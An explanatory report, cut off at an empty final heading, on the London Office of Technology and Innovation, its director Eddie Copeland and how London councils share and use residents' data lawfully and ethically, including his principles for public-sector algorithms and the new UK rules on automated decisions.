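# Eddie Copeland and LOTI on data ethics and responsible data use in London councils

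## What LOTI is, who Eddie Copeland is, and the rules on council data

The London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) is a membership body that helps London's councils work together on technology, data and innovation. On data, it designs the procedures and documents that let one council share residents' records lawfully with another, runs projects that link those records, and publishes guidance on using them responsibly. Eddie Copeland has directed LOTI since it began in 2019.

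London has 33 local authorities: 32 boroughs, each with its own elected council, and the City of London, the historic financial district. They hold records on who rents a council home, which children have a social worker, who needs care at home and who has fallen behind with council tax. Residents who distrust their council can't leave it as easily as they could leave a bank, because they would usually have to move house. Councils can use these records to help residents. Think Digital Partners' *From silos to safeguarding* (2025) describes the use of data to spot people at risk before their arrears lead to court or homelessness. The records also need protecting. Attackers hit Hackney Council in October 2020 and three London boroughs in November 2025.

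### Origins, members and money

The idea came from the Mayor of London, who proposed such a body in a 2018 plan for digital services. That October, the Greater London Authority (GLA), the city-wide government that the Mayor leads, produced a draft business plan, *London Office for Technology & Innovation* (2018). It described a "digital collaboration deficit", in which boroughs ran similar projects in parallel, managed data in different ways and had little shared evidence of what had worked.

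LOTI launched on 10 June 2019 and started formal operations on 15 July, according to its own slides. The planners had counted on about eight boroughs joining and would have dropped the scheme with fewer than six, according to the Mayor's funding decision, the Greater London Authority's *MD2373 London Office of Technology and Innovation*. Fifteen joined. Membership had reached 27 by October 2023, according to the Greater London Authority's *Evaluation of the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI)* (2024), and 28 by March 2024. It was still 28 in March 2026, when the GLA renewed its grant in the decision *London Office of Technology and Innovation* (2026). The staff grew from three to 13 over the same years.

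LOTI sits within London Councils, the cross-party association that represents all 33 authorities. London Councils engages the staff and receives the GLA's grant on LOTI's behalf. Each member borough originally paid £30,000 a year, or £22,500 if it shared an IT service with another council. The standard fee rose to £33,000 in the 2025–26 financial year. The GLA and London Councils each add £100,000. The core budget is now about £1 million a year, up from £440,000 in the original plan, and the GLA's share has fallen from roughly 23% to 10%. The boroughs pay for most of LOTI, and the GLA's funding is not guaranteed far ahead. The GLA approved the 2025–26 grant on 9 March 2026, three weeks before that financial year ended, and left funding for later years to be decided in the Mayor's budget.

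LOTI also receives grants for particular projects, which had reached £3 million by July 2023. Most of that money went to helping people get online. The rest included £340,000 from central government and boroughs for a platform that combines records on rough sleeping, and £120,000 from the Metropolitan Police and the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime towards a specialist post, the pan-London information governance lead. Information governance means the checks, documents and staff roles that an organisation uses to make sure it handles data lawfully and securely. The police therefore helped to pay for the person who designs data sharing for London's councils, and some of the resulting work is of direct interest to the police. Copeland's annual review for LOTI (2026) lists high-risk offenders, the coordination of counter-terrorism CCTV and child safeguarding among the subjects on which LOTI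 has supported sharing.

### Persuasion without powers

LOTI cannot compel a borough to do anything. Boroughs choose whether to join, and members choose which projects to take part in. The 2018 business plan stated that LOTI did not aim to control boroughs' technology spending or decisions, and it described the founding group as a "coalition of the willing".

LOTI's staff first assumed that every borough should join every project, Copeland said in an early 2022 interview with Computer Weekly, *Eddie Copeland, director, London Office of Technology and Innovation*. They now look for at least three interested boroughs and design something that others could adopt later. They also stopped choosing projects by vote, which Copeland found produced an incoherent collection. In a March 2024 Q&A for LOTI, he explained that his team now proposes projects and the boroughs' heads of technology decide on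 them at a monthly meeting.

Copeland names data sharing as the notable exception to this freedom. LOTI insists on a single approach to it because the rules only work if everyone follows them, but this insistence has no legal force. Each council is legally responsible for the data it holds, and using a LOTI template would not excuse unlawful sharing. London-wide arrangements also need the councils that have never joined LOTI. The common practices are therefore set out as promises. The Greater London Authority's *Six measures for borough data and IG teams* lists six actions that London local government commits to take. One is to use the Information Governance Group for London (IGfL), which represents the boroughs' information governance leads, as the main forum for drafting and vetting agreements that cover the capital.

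Persuasion does not always work, even with members. One borough leader told the GLA's evaluators about an attempt to list the software each member used and when the contracts expired. The leader said every council should have such a register, yet only one or two supplied it. Another interviewee said that London "is not one city, it is at least 33 cities".

London Councils' Executive Committee and two borough chief executives formally oversee LOTI. Copeland considers the boroughs' yearly decision to renew membership a much more real form of control, and has said that LOTI will be finished on the day boroughs find collaboration more trouble than it is worth. In its 2026 decision, the GLA rates the likelihood of boroughs leaving as medium, partly because of the financial pressure on councils.

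Busy officials are free to ignore LOTI's advice on responsible data use, so LOTI has to make following it attractive. By March 2026 it had produced more than 70 guides, toolkits and templates, but that count doesn't measure how many councils changed what they do.

### Eddie Copeland

Before joining LOTI, Copeland was Head of Technology Policy at Policy Exchange, a London think tank, and then Director of Government Innovation at Nesta, an innovation foundation. He had been at Nesta for three and a half years when LOTI appointed him, according to *Eddie Copeland to head London Office of Technology and Innovation* (Say, May 2019). He has written seven think tank reports on government use of technology and data, and at Nesta he drafted principles for how public bodies should use algorithms. He has sat on the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit for the trustworthy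 use of data, according to *Eddie Copeland*, a speaker profile from ANZSOG, an Australian and New Zealand school of government.

Copeland has long argued for the Office of Data Analytics, a team that combines data from several public bodies in a city so that they can direct their services better. He wrote in 2024 that he had spent a decade making the case for such offices and that LOTI now performs the role for London. The experience seems to have humbled him somewhat. In the 2022 interview he said of his earlier recommendations that the reality was "way harder than any of my reports".

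He was still LOTI's director in late November 2026, according to its *Our Team* page. On 18 September that year, he published an article on LOTI's blog about a proposed Centre for New Public Services, where boroughs would design replacements for services they can no longer sustain.

Much of the public information about LOTI comes from Copeland and his staff, who depend on boroughs renewing their membership. The main outside assessment, a 2024 evaluation, is not fully independent either, because LOTI commissioned it from the GLA, which helps to fund LOTI. Both facts are reasons to check the evidence for these sources' claims, though neither makes the claims wrong.

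### The rules, applied to free school meals

In the year to June 2026, LOTI completed a pilot in which four boroughs used data to enrol about 300 pupils for free school meals without waiting for their parents to apply. A simplified, imaginary version illustrates the main rules. A girl lives in one borough and goes to school in the next. Her home council knows from its benefits records that her family has a low income, but the neighbouring council, which arranges the school meals, does not know this.

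The family's name, address and benefits are personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. The main law on personal data is the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), the version of the European Union (EU) regulation that Britain kept after leaving the EU. It applies to the home council when it looks up the record, and to the neighbouring council once it receives a copy.

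Both councils need a legal basis for using personal data, which must be one of a short list of grounds set out in law. Councils rely more often on the ground that they are carrying out a public task set down in law than on consent. Consent often suits them badly because a resident who depends on a service may find it hard to refuse. More sensitive information, such as a child's health or ethnicity, requires a further justification.

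The councils also need a stated purpose. The home council collected the family's details to pay benefits. Before using them to arrange school meals, it must establish that the law permits the new use, and it must normally tell people about it. Any further use would need its own justification, for example if the neighbouring council later wanted the same list to chase parents' debts.

The officials would next write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which covers the risks that a project poses to people. The law requires one when the risk is likely to be high, and matching children's records between organisations can meet that test. The officials would describe what data moves where, ask whether they need all of it, and write down what could go wrong, such as matching the wrong child or revealing the address of a mother who has fled a violent partner. They would then set out how to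 reduce each risk. Both of the GLA's funding decisions make LOTI's staff responsible for ensuring that DPIAs are done when LOTI's projects need them.

The two councils would record the result in a data sharing agreement, which sets out what data organisations will share, why, on what legal basis and with what safeguards. The agreement might limit the exchange to names, dates of birth and whether each person is eligible, and set a date for deleting the list. This is not difficult for two councils sharing one list, but it takes a lot of work when 33 authorities, each with its own lawyers and information governance staff, have to agree on the same text.

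Councils must also comply with the Public Sector Equality Duty. Under section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, public authorities must pay "due regard" to ending discrimination, making opportunities more equal and improving relations between different groups. The Act protects characteristics such as race, disability, sex, age and religion. If a matching program often failed on names transliterated from Arabic or Bengali, some children would go without lunch as a result, and a council ought to check for this before it starts. The duty covers what a council considers when it makes a decision, and does not guarantee an equal result.

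The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates data protection. It issues guidance, investigates complaints and can fine organisations. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the law that the ICO enforces. Most of the Act's data protection provisions came into force on 5 February 2026, and a requirement for organisations to have a complaints procedure was due to follow on 19 June, according to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026). The Act also replaces the Information Commissioner with a new body, the Information Commission. In March 2026 the government told peers that this change still needed a further legal instrument, according to the debate published in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision) Regulations* (2026).

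### Where law ends and ethics begins

A council could follow all these rules and still treat people in ways many residents would resent. LOTI defines data ethics as good practice in how organisations collect, use and share data, especially where their activities could affect people or society. This definition builds on one from the Open Data Institute and comes from LOTI's *Data & AI Ethics Capabilities Framework* (2022), a set of recommendations for councils that LOTI has since revised to cover artificial intelligence.

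LOTI puts compliance first. In its view, a council that follows UK GDPR and the equality duty has already gone a long way towards acting ethically, because those laws express moral commitments. It gives two reasons why a council may still want to go further. The first is that new technology can raise moral problems before the law catches up. LOTI itself had to widen its framework, published in September 2022 as guidance on data alone, once councils took an interest in AI.

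LOTI's other reason is that some moral responsibilities will never be in a statute, however quickly Parliament legislates, so organisations have to work them out for themselves. In the school meals example, a few parents may have known about the free lunches and decided not to claim them, out of pride or a wish for privacy. A council might find a lawful way to enrol their children anyway. A legal basis and a completed DPIA may not settle whether it should ask the parents first, or how hard it should make it for them to say no.

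Law and ethics overlap more than this suggests. UK GDPR requires organisations to use personal data fairly and transparently, and fairness can cover much of what people call ethics. A council that secretly used residents' records in ways they didn't expect might be breaking the law as well as behaving badly. Officials may therefore mistake a legal duty for a purely ethical one and come to think of it as optional.

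That mistake was easier to make with LOTI's earlier wording. *Putting Data Ethics into Practice* defined data ethics as going "beyond the legal obligations of local government", which could suggest that ethics starts only once the legal paperwork is complete. The revised framework treats the paperwork as part of the ethical work, which seems the better account. However, the older version usefully tied good practice to residents' ethical expectations, which a council cannot meet without first finding out what they are.

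## Copeland's case for earning trust before councils use algorithms

Well before he ran LOTI, Copeland was asking public bodies to do more than the law requires when they use algorithms. In February 2018 he set out a draft code in Nesta's *10 principles for public sector use of algorithmic decision making*. It covered both decisions that software makes and decisions that staff make with its help. He argued that governments need such a code more than companies do, because people cannot opt out of a service that only the state provides.

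Copeland gave further reasons in January 2019, in slides that form half of Coldicutt and Copeland's *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias*. (Rachel Coldicutt ran Doteveryone, a think tank on responsible technology, at the time.) He argued that public bodies deal with very vulnerable people and make decisions that can change lives. A wrong parking fine is a nuisance, but a wrong decision about council housing or probation can do lasting damage.

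Copeland also has a practical reason for earning trust first. In a March 2018 speech, published as Nesta's *From analytics to AI*, he warned that repeated mistakes could make the technology "untouchable for years". A few months later, in Nesta's *20 questions for public sector use of algorithmic decision making*, he wrote that one major early blunder might be enough. As evidence that officials misjudge public opinion, he cited national ID cards, which the government scrapped in 2010, and care.data, an NHS plan to gather GP records centrally, which ended in 2016.

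He still holds this view. In LOTI's *Putting in place the enabling conditions for AI*, dated 5 May 2026, he told councils that using residents' data in ways that "spook" them would "set the whole positive use of AI back by years".

### Testing the claim about blunders

The practical argument depends on the claim that one failed project blocks later ones. ID cards and care.data show that officials misread the public, but they don't establish that claim.

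Hackney Council is a London test case. From 2015 it paid the software company Xantura £361,400 and tried out a system that alerted social workers to children at risk of maltreatment. The system drew on data including records of school exclusions, youth offending and domestic abuse. An innovation programme at London Councils provided £91,400 of the money. London Councils also promoted the system in its *Venture Spotlight* and later became LOTI's host.

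Hackney did not tell the families, saying that doing so could prejudice the process. It also kept the model's indicators secret at Xantura's request, according to Hackney Citizen's *Hackney Council pays £360k to data firm whose software profiles troubled families*. A campaigner told the paper that this could undermine public trust.

The council then dropped the system, saying the data was too limited and too variable in quality to produce useful insights, according to Hackney Citizen's *Town Hall drops pilot programme profiling families without their knowledge* (2019). It did not give public anger as the reason. The alerts had identified seven children previously unknown to the council who would benefit from early help, but staff did not act on any alerts during the trial. A local Liberal Democrat, Darren Martin, said the council had also shelved plans for a similar system to predict council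 tax defaults. This was the closest the case came to a wider setback, though he did not link it to a public outcry.

Disappointing performance is a common reason for abandoning such systems. Carnegie UK's *Automating Public Services* identified 61 occasions in several countries when public bodies cancelled or paused them. The researchers' summary, the University of Southampton's *Governments' use of automated decision-making systems reflects systemic issues of injustice*, stressed how often the systems were less effective than expected, though campaigning, journalism and legal action also mattered. Councils continued to use analytics after Hackney's failure. Five years later, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Critical analytics?* (2024) studied one such system, OneView, and recommended that councils define success before they deploy one.

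Hackney is a mild test, because few residents knew about the trial. A much more public failure came in August 2020, when an algorithm set A-level grades after the pandemic stopped exams. The Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Decision-making by algorithm must meet Nolan’s tests* (2020) describes the "outcry and confusion" that followed. Yet in government polling that October, the share of people who disagreed with algorithms in principle had risen only slightly, to 23%. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Public trust and transparency* (2020) concluded that this did not suggest a "step change" in attitudes.

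The Dutch government fell in 2021 over the perceived discriminatory use of automated systems to detect benefits fraud, as Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) reminded London's councils. These cases suggest that a blunder can end a project or bring down a government, but they are weak evidence that it turns the public against algorithms in general for years. Copeland's rules don't depend on that idea, because a family has a good claim to know that software has flagged their child even if no outcry would follow.

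### From ten principles to ten questions

Copeland begins his 2018 code by arguing that staff who use an algorithm should have a plain description of what it does and what it is for. His example is a model that predicts which properties in Cardiff are unlicensed shared houses. An inspector who read the description would know that the model used two years of past cases and did not account for who owned the building.

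Public bodies should also publish the algorithm's training data and assumptions, a risk assessment and a list of its inputs. The list would let outsiders check whether a model was using an input as a stand-in for something improper, such as a person's name for their religion. Where publication would help fraudsters, auditors would see the details instead.

Other principles concern what happens when a decision goes wrong:

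- The public body must tell people when an algorithm has informed their treatment, even in part, because they can't challenge something they don't know about.
- A named senior official, or the holder of a named post, is formally responsible for actions that follow from the algorithm's output. Copeland expected this to deter leaders from deploying systems they did not understand.
- Auditors get an identical test copy, or "sandbox", so that they can change the inputs and see what happens. He thought this more practical than publishing code that few people could interpret.
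- In high-risk areas, public bodies join an insurance scheme that compensates people harmed by mistaken decisions.

The remaining principles would require public bodies to rate each algorithm's risk from one to five, hold suppliers to the same standards and publish evaluations. In his March speech, Copeland said the whole code came down to one "hunch" that staff should not use AI to inform a decision if they could not reasonably understand the AI's aims, function and limits.

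After receiving comments, he turned the principles into 20 questions about an algorithm's purpose, intended outcomes, workings, biases and accountability. His rule was that a public body should not use an algorithm on live decisions unless it could sufficiently answer all of them.

He soon decided that 20 was too many to be useful and cut the list to ten. In Nesta's *10 questions to answer before using AI in public sector*, he estimated that a simple, low-risk use would take a few minutes to check, and a consequential one much longer. His January 2019 slides list eight principles, without the original risk scale or the insurance scheme, which was the only principle that promised money to people an algorithm had harmed.

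Copeland also softened his firm rule in Nesta's *Does the public sector really need a code of AI ethics?*, where he proposed to "ditch the codes" and trust public servants, with training and the ten questions to guide them. He still thought it unacceptable to deploy AI without answers to those questions. But if a system was too complex for a detailed answer, staff would judge whether that was reason enough to stop.

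Copeland had wanted standards partly because the public sector had a record of misjudging public opinion, yet he now proposed to rely on its judgement. He hoped the reputational penalty for mistakes would be "incentive enough", but that risk did not lead Hackney to tell families about its trial.

### The objections he received

Some readers of the draft code compared it to the rule that a person with a red flag must walk ahead of early motor vehicles. Copeland replied that the comparison supports his case. People were unsure whether cars were safe, so a cautious rule made sense until they gained confidence, and more detailed regulations eventually replaced it. This is a fair defence of temporary caution, but it doesn't show that any particular rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and Copeland did not say what evidence would justify relaxing the rules in his code.

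Tom Forth, another reader, made the harder objection. He took the first two principles and replaced "algorithm" with "policy decision". It seemed just as reasonable to ask that every policy decision come with a statement of its aims, its assumptions and its possible biases. Why, then, should software face a test that officials do not? Copeland called this "a good and fair challenge" and gave four replies:

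- New technology needs a higher bar at first, while people learn how it differs from older ways of deciding.
- People prefer human decisions, perhaps irrationally, because they can hold a person to account.
- Some algorithms may become too complex for anyone to trace a decision, much as analysts before the 2008 financial crisis lost track of the products they had created.
- Software can repeat a mistake at massive scale.

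Copeland's strongest point is about scale. A prejudiced housing officer harms the people on one caseload, while a faulty model could harm every applicant in the borough. But a badly written allocations policy could do the same without any software, so Forth's point partly holds. Complexity is a good reason for caution about only some systems, since a short list of weighted factors may be easier to inspect than an officer's intuition. The preference for human accountability is weaker still, because Copeland's own code would provide a named official to hold accountable. His replies justify strict tests for decisions that are opaque or affect many people, whether or not a computer makes them, but not a special test for all algorithms.

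### Three levels of AI

Copeland had doubts about codes because he thought safeguards stop working as AI becomes more complex. In his January 2019 slides, he described three levels.

At level 1, people choose the factors and machine learning calculates how much each one counts. Firefighters might list what makes a building dangerous, and the software would use past data to weight each item. At level 2, the software also finds the factors, using a fixed body of data. It might analyse thousands of social workers' case notes to predict which children are likely to enter care. At level 3, the model keeps changing as new data arrives. Copeland's example is a police system that analyses live CCTV and sound from dozens of train stations for suspicious behaviour.

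He then rated 18 common safeguards at each level. Half of them appear below, with "no" standing for his "extremely hard / impossible".

| Safeguard | Level 1: fire-risk factors | Level 2: case notes | Level 3: live CCTV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the training data | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Find and reduce bias in the training data | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Avoid data on race, religion and similar factors | Yes | No | No |
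| Find and reduce bias in the model's assumptions | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Explain the model's factors and function | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Provide an identical test copy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hold a person accountable | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Make the use known and allow appeals | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Oversee and evaluate the system | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first outright failure comes at level 2, where a council could delete the ethnicity field from its records, but a model that reads case notes may still infer ethnicity from other details. At level 3, the test copy also fails, because auditors would be examining a copy of a model that had since changed.

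Some of the ratings are debatable. A council can name a responsible official for any system it buys, but that person might not be able to know enough about the system to deserve the blame. Copeland also rated compliance with data protection law as only sometimes possible at level 3, but a council that cannot comply is not allowed to run the system.

Copeland was somewhat reassured by his belief that most public sector AI was closer to level 1 than level 3, which made a code workable "for now". His May 2026 article discusses tools that write notes and draft reports for staff, and chatbots that deal with residents. Many such tools run on large language models. He does not place them on his scale himself, so any placement is inferred from his definitions.

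They belong at level 3 for their training data, because they learn from enormous quantities of unstructured text that a council could not publish or inspect. They operate more like level 2, because a version usually stays fixed until the supplier replaces it. A council could therefore test one, for example by submitting the same case notes under different names and comparing the summaries. Their role in decisions varies. A tool that summarises a home visit doesn't make the decision, but its summary may pass to a manager and then to a panel, and a missing sentence could affect the result. This resembles the long chain of decisions that Copeland assigned to level 3.

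On this reading, "for now" no longer applies to much of what councils use. Staff may also not apply Copeland's ten questions to note-taking tools, because they may not think of note-taking as algorithmic decision making.

### What transparency does for trust

Copeland's principles assume that openness helps public bodies earn trust. The research company BritainThinks tested this for the government in April and May 2021, before chatbots such as ChatGPT had made AI familiar, and reported the results in *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021). It recruited 36 people, 32 of whom completed several weeks of discussion about algorithms in parking, policing and recruitment.

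Participants wanted full information to exist somewhere but did not expect to read it unless something went wrong. BritainThinks therefore concluded that publication alone was unlikely to increase trust much, and that signs, letters and other direct notices would do more, especially when the stakes were high. This supports Copeland's principle of telling people more than his principles on publishing data and inputs. Publishing these mainly helps journalists and other experts check systems on the public's behalf.

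Openness sometimes reduced trust. One woman's confidence in an algorithm for allocating police officers fell from seven out of ten to five, and she worried that information about risks would alarm people. The sample is far too small to establish how common this is, but her response shows that a council can't treat rising trust as proof of honest communication, because some residents may, perhaps rightly, trust a system less once they understand it.

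Residents in a more recent exercise wanted proof that AI improved services. Between November 2025 and May 2026, 95 people in Cambridgeshire discussed council uses of AI online. Of these, 29 attended a workshop, and 26 people returned to examine six real projects. According to ai@cam's *AI in Local Government* (2026), they asked for a named person responsible for each application, as Copeland had in 2018. They also wanted active reporting of failures and figures on services from before and after a tool was introduced.

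Participants' doubts often had little to do with algorithms. When they heard about a model that would predict which council homes needed repairs, some said that councils already knew about bad housing and did nothing. Another project uses almost a decade of housing data from Camden, a London borough, to study how people bid for council homes. Participants feared it would repeat old biases and give applicants false hope, since it would not create more homes.

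ai@cam, a University of Cambridge programme, both commissioned this dialogue and supports the six projects, and a discussion among volunteers shows what people ask for more reliably than what would change their minds. Even so, it exposes a gap in Copeland's early rules. They require public bodies to evaluate their algorithms, but they say little about whether a council has the money and staff to act on what an algorithm finds.

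Councils are not required to do most of this. According to Shoosmiths, a national transparency standard requires central government to publish records of the algorithms it uses in public decisions, but that requirement does not yet cover councils.

### Human oversight and the new law

Copeland's other main remedy is a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews or can change an automated output before it takes effect. He wrote in 2018 that public bodies should rarely use algorithms without one. LOTI later began to doubt whether this worked. In 2025 it started a research project on how effective people are at reducing AI's risks, what makes their involvement meaningful, and how councils should design their role, as reported in Say's *LOTI looks at ‘humans in the loop’ in AI deployments*. A reviewer may lack the time or skill to challenge the software, or be unable to see how it reached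 its answer.

Copeland has since warned that experienced staff who can now correct AI-drafted reports may lose that ability after three years of relying on them. He calls this a "skills debt".

In May 2026 LOTI published the legal report by Shoosmiths. LOTI's *Humans in the Lead* describes the title as a deliberate move away from "in the loop". LOTI's principle is that someone must always be able to control an automated process, explain what happened and respond to residents.

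The law has moved in the other direction. UK GDPR used to prohibit solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless the person consented, a contract made the decision necessary, or another law authorised it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) replaced that rule. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and a council may make one on any suitable legal basis, including its public tasks. The old restrictions now apply mainly to decisions that use more sensitive kinds of personal data.

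Data protection law may now permit software to refuse a resident's council tax discount without an officer looking at the case, provided the decision uses no sensitive data. Equality law and the limits on delegating a council's powers still apply. The resident keeps the right to an explanation, to put their side, to contest the decision and to have a person intervene.

These provisions took effect in February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Shoosmiths described the law as it stood on 1 January, and LOTI still called the changes "upcoming" when it released the report. An official who relied on either could think the old prohibition still applied. The ICO's detailed guidance was also not final at that point, because its consultation on a draft ran until 29 May (ICO, 2026).

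Shoosmiths explains that the change matters for oversight because the prohibition gave councils a reason to involve a person in each significant decision. In 2023 the ICO reported no concerns about automated benefits and housing decisions in councils, largely because it had found none made without human involvement. Councils can now involve a person only at the end of the process, to review cases when residents ask. This protects only residents who know that software made the decision and feel able to complain, so Copeland's principle of telling residents about it becomes more important.

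The duty to explain automated decisions may slow councils down. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that organisations must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" in an automated decision. The ruling does not bind British courts but may persuade them. Shoosmiths thinks the duty could be a powerful deterrent, since even developers cannot fully explain some AI systems. In his 2019 slides, Copeland called explainability the biggest unresolved issue and asked whether public bodies should avoid AI they could not explain. The law is moving towards that position for significant decisions made without a human.

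A supplier's secrecy is also a poor excuse. In a 2020 case about police facial recognition, the Court of Appeal held that a manufacturer's commercial confidentiality did not release the police from their equality duty. Hackney had earlier accepted a similar request for confidentiality from Xantura. Copeland's rule that public bodies should buy only from suppliers who can meet his principles would have helped in both cases.

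Assigning a reviewer does not satisfy the law either. Shoosmiths advises that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome, and that choosing the data that goes into a system does not count as meaningful involvement. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports that organisations apply this standard inconsistently. The regulator also spoke to 30 employers about recruitment and found that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions, as quoted in Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. That finding is about recruitment, not council services, but a busy housing officer could just as easily slip into approving whatever the software suggests.

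The legal report does not answer LOTI's question about how effective human reviewers are. Answering it requires evidence from practice, some of which a council could gather by adding known errors to the outputs its reviewers check and counting how many they catch.

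## How LOTI has tried to speed up data sharing between councils

In April 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, London's boroughs were trying to find children who might need help. Free school meals were a useful sign that a family was struggling, but a council often didn't know that a child received them if the child went to school in another borough. LOTI and the Information Governance Group for London (IGfL) drew up a data sharing agreement to fix this. In October 2020, Copeland wrote in LOTI's *Let's finally fix data sharing in London* that the paperwork had taken two days, but that the boroughs then shared no data.

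A week after the agreement, the GLA helped LOTI count how many children on free school meals attended school outside their home borough, according to LOTI's *COVID Response*. Councils received a table of totals, which showed how many of their children this applied to but not who they were.

Two days was far faster than usual. Copeland wrote that some arrangements between several boroughs had taken six months or more, and according to LOTI's *Data Foundations*, the information governance alone has sometimes taken between six months and a year. Much of LOTI's data work since then has aimed to shorten that process. The school meals case is a problem for this strategy, because the boroughs had finished the paperwork but still shared no children's records. Copeland blamed the lack of a common route for the data, which meant each borough had to exchange records separately with many others.

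### The four-step method

Copeland thinks many data projects go wrong before anyone drafts an agreement, because officials decide to collect all the data and see what it shows. He saw this happen at Nesta, which spent six months from late 2016 mapping data on alcohol abuse with councils in north-east England. The local organisations then could not work out what the map would help them do differently.

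Copeland (2019), in *A four-step approach to collaborative data projects*, set out questions to ask first. In slightly updated wording, they are:

1. What specific problem do we want to solve? ("Homelessness is growing" is too general.)
2. Who could do what differently if they had better information?
3. What would that person need to see on a screen, such as a map, a list or an alert?
4. What data would that take, and can we obtain it and use it lawfully?

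Copeland considers the second question the most important and the one people most often try to skip. If nobody could act differently with the data, the council doesn't need a data project, and the real obstacle may be money or politics. Answering the question also helps with the law, because a council must state why it needs personal data, such as a list of residents in debt, before it can identify a legal basis for sharing it.

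The method is better at stopping pointless projects than unwelcome ones, since a debt collector could easily answer all four questions. Copeland's 2019 version dealt with this only in the fourth step, where he told officials to ask whether they should share data just because they could. By September 2023 the method had six steps, with ethics as the fifth, as he explained in LOTI's *Can data help me solve this problem?* The new final step covers what a project needs besides data.

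### School meals again, and rough sleeping

LOTI later returned to the school meals problem with Lambeth, Lewisham, Southwark and Wandsworth. LOTI's *Free School Meals (FSM) Cross-Borough Data Sharing Pilot* (2025) describes the project in enough detail to follow it through the four steps.

Some boroughs enrol eligible children automatically, but they could only identify those who both lived and went to school in the borough. For other children, the school's borough held the school census, which lists pupils, while the home borough held the benefits records. The group drafted a letter to families whom the existing checks had missed, which also told them about the data sharing. To contact these families, officers needed to see a short list of children who appeared to qualify.

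The fourth step produced most of the safeguards. The boroughs shared school census records under a data sharing agreement written for the pilot. Only one or two named officers in each borough could open the data. They had a month to match it and had to delete the records of any child who did not match.

The boroughs found about 300 people whom LOTI described as "potentially eligible", so the number of children who got a free lunch may be lower. Matching was harder than expected because boroughs format addresses differently. The group had made each property's unique reference number optional, then found that reliable matching required it. LOTI also concluded that its "low-tech" way of moving the data was good enough for a pilot but not for a larger scheme.

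It therefore took about five years to turn a two-day agreement into a working exchange, which covered four of 33 boroughs. Copeland has since written, in *Reaping the benefits of collaboration on technology and innovation piece by piece*, that LOTI shared this data so that no child goes hungry because of where they attend school. This fairly describes the aim, but LOTI has published results only from the pilot.

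The rough sleeping project has gone much further, with LOTI combining data from every borough and eight major homelessness charities. Rough sleepers move across borough boundaries, so no single council can see the pattern. The combined data lets housing teams view rough sleeping across the city and plan ways to prevent it. LOTI also wrote guidance to help smaller charities take part lawfully. Single Homeless Project, one of the charities involved, said the advice gave it the confidence to change its policy and privacy notices and join the pilot. Copeland describes what housing teams can now see and plan, but he does not give evidence that fewer people sleep outside.

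### The six measures of October 2020

In his October 2020 article, Copeland also urged boroughs to adopt six measures by the end of that year. He warned that the measures would make a difference only if most boroughs adopted them. LOTI's *Six measures for borough data and IG teams to improve London data* (2020) pairs each measure with a fault in the existing system.

| Measure | Fault it addresses | Position in 2026 |
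|---|---|---|
| Four-step method | Projects gather data with no action in mind | Survives, with six steps |
| London Datastore as the default platform | Each borough needs a separate link to every other | Survives, but the GLA planned in 2025 to rebuild it |
| IGfL as the main forum for agreements | Each borough proposes its own version | Survives |
| Seven-step information governance process | Boroughs follow different processes and consult specialists too late | No longer on LOTI's main list |
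| Information Sharing Gateway for agreements | Officials edit different copies of one document | Survives |
| Dapian for DPIAs | Officials edit different copies of one assessment | No longer on LOTI's main list |

The Datastore is the GLA's website for publishing London's data, and organisations can also use it to exchange restricted data securely. Copeland argues for it on the grounds that a central store requires fewer links between authorities. London would need 528 links for each of 33 authorities to share data directly with the other 32 (33 × 32 ÷ 2, because each link serves two authorities), but only 33 links to connect them all to one central store.

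The sum is correct, but it describes the extreme case in which everyone shares with everyone. A central store reduces the number of technical connections, but each new use of personal data still needs its own purpose and legal basis. A store that holds data from many councils is also a more attractive target for attackers.

The Information Sharing Gateway lets several organisations work on one copy of an agreement online. An information governance group in Lancashire and Cumbria developed it, according to UKAuthority's *LOTI outlines six steps for data sharing*, and London boroughs can use it for free.

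Dapian, a tool that LOTI helped to fund, guides staff through a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). It cost £10,000 a year plus VAT, and LOTI claimed that it saved about £1,200 of staff time per assessment. At full price, a borough would break even at nine assessments a year, or eight with the 15% discount for LOTI members. The Greater London Authority (GLA) later used a licence fee of £8,000 and a saving of £1,475, which lower the break-even point to six, but the GLA's estimate of the time saved came from one borough that had helped to develop the tool. Eight boroughs subscribed in the first year, when LOTI paid. Nobody recorded how many DPIAs they produced, and the GLA could not establish how many boroughs kept their subscriptions.

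The seven-step process specifies the actions, roles and tools needed at each stage of a project. It followed a five-stage sequence that appears in the slides for LOTI's *Information Governance Workshop* (2019), along with recommendations for improving it:

- **Statement of intent:** the councils agree in general terms to share data.
- **Idea:** service managers propose a project, with guidance on which problems data can help to solve.
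- **Concept review:** information governance leads examine the proposal before anyone designs it in detail.
- **DPIA:** staff assess the risks on a common template.
- **Data sharing agreement:** the organisations write and agree the terms on the Gateway.

LOTI asked the workshop whether any steps were missing, and the process it endorsed a year later had seven steps. The most useful change was probably to involve the specialists early, since a legal problem is much easier to fix in a proposal than in a finished system. Dapian was slightly at odds with this, because one of its selling points was that staff could complete a DPIA without relying on those specialists.

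By November 2026, LOTI's *Information Governance Hub* listed templates, a guide to DPIAs and instructions for drafting agreements jointly, but not Dapian or the seven-step process. Some boroughs may still use Dapian or the process. The GLA had already found that shared software worked less well than shared agreements, because boroughs differed in their needs and in how much time and money they could invest. Price may also matter, since boroughs can use the Gateway for free but have to pay for Dapian.

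### One agreement for the whole of London

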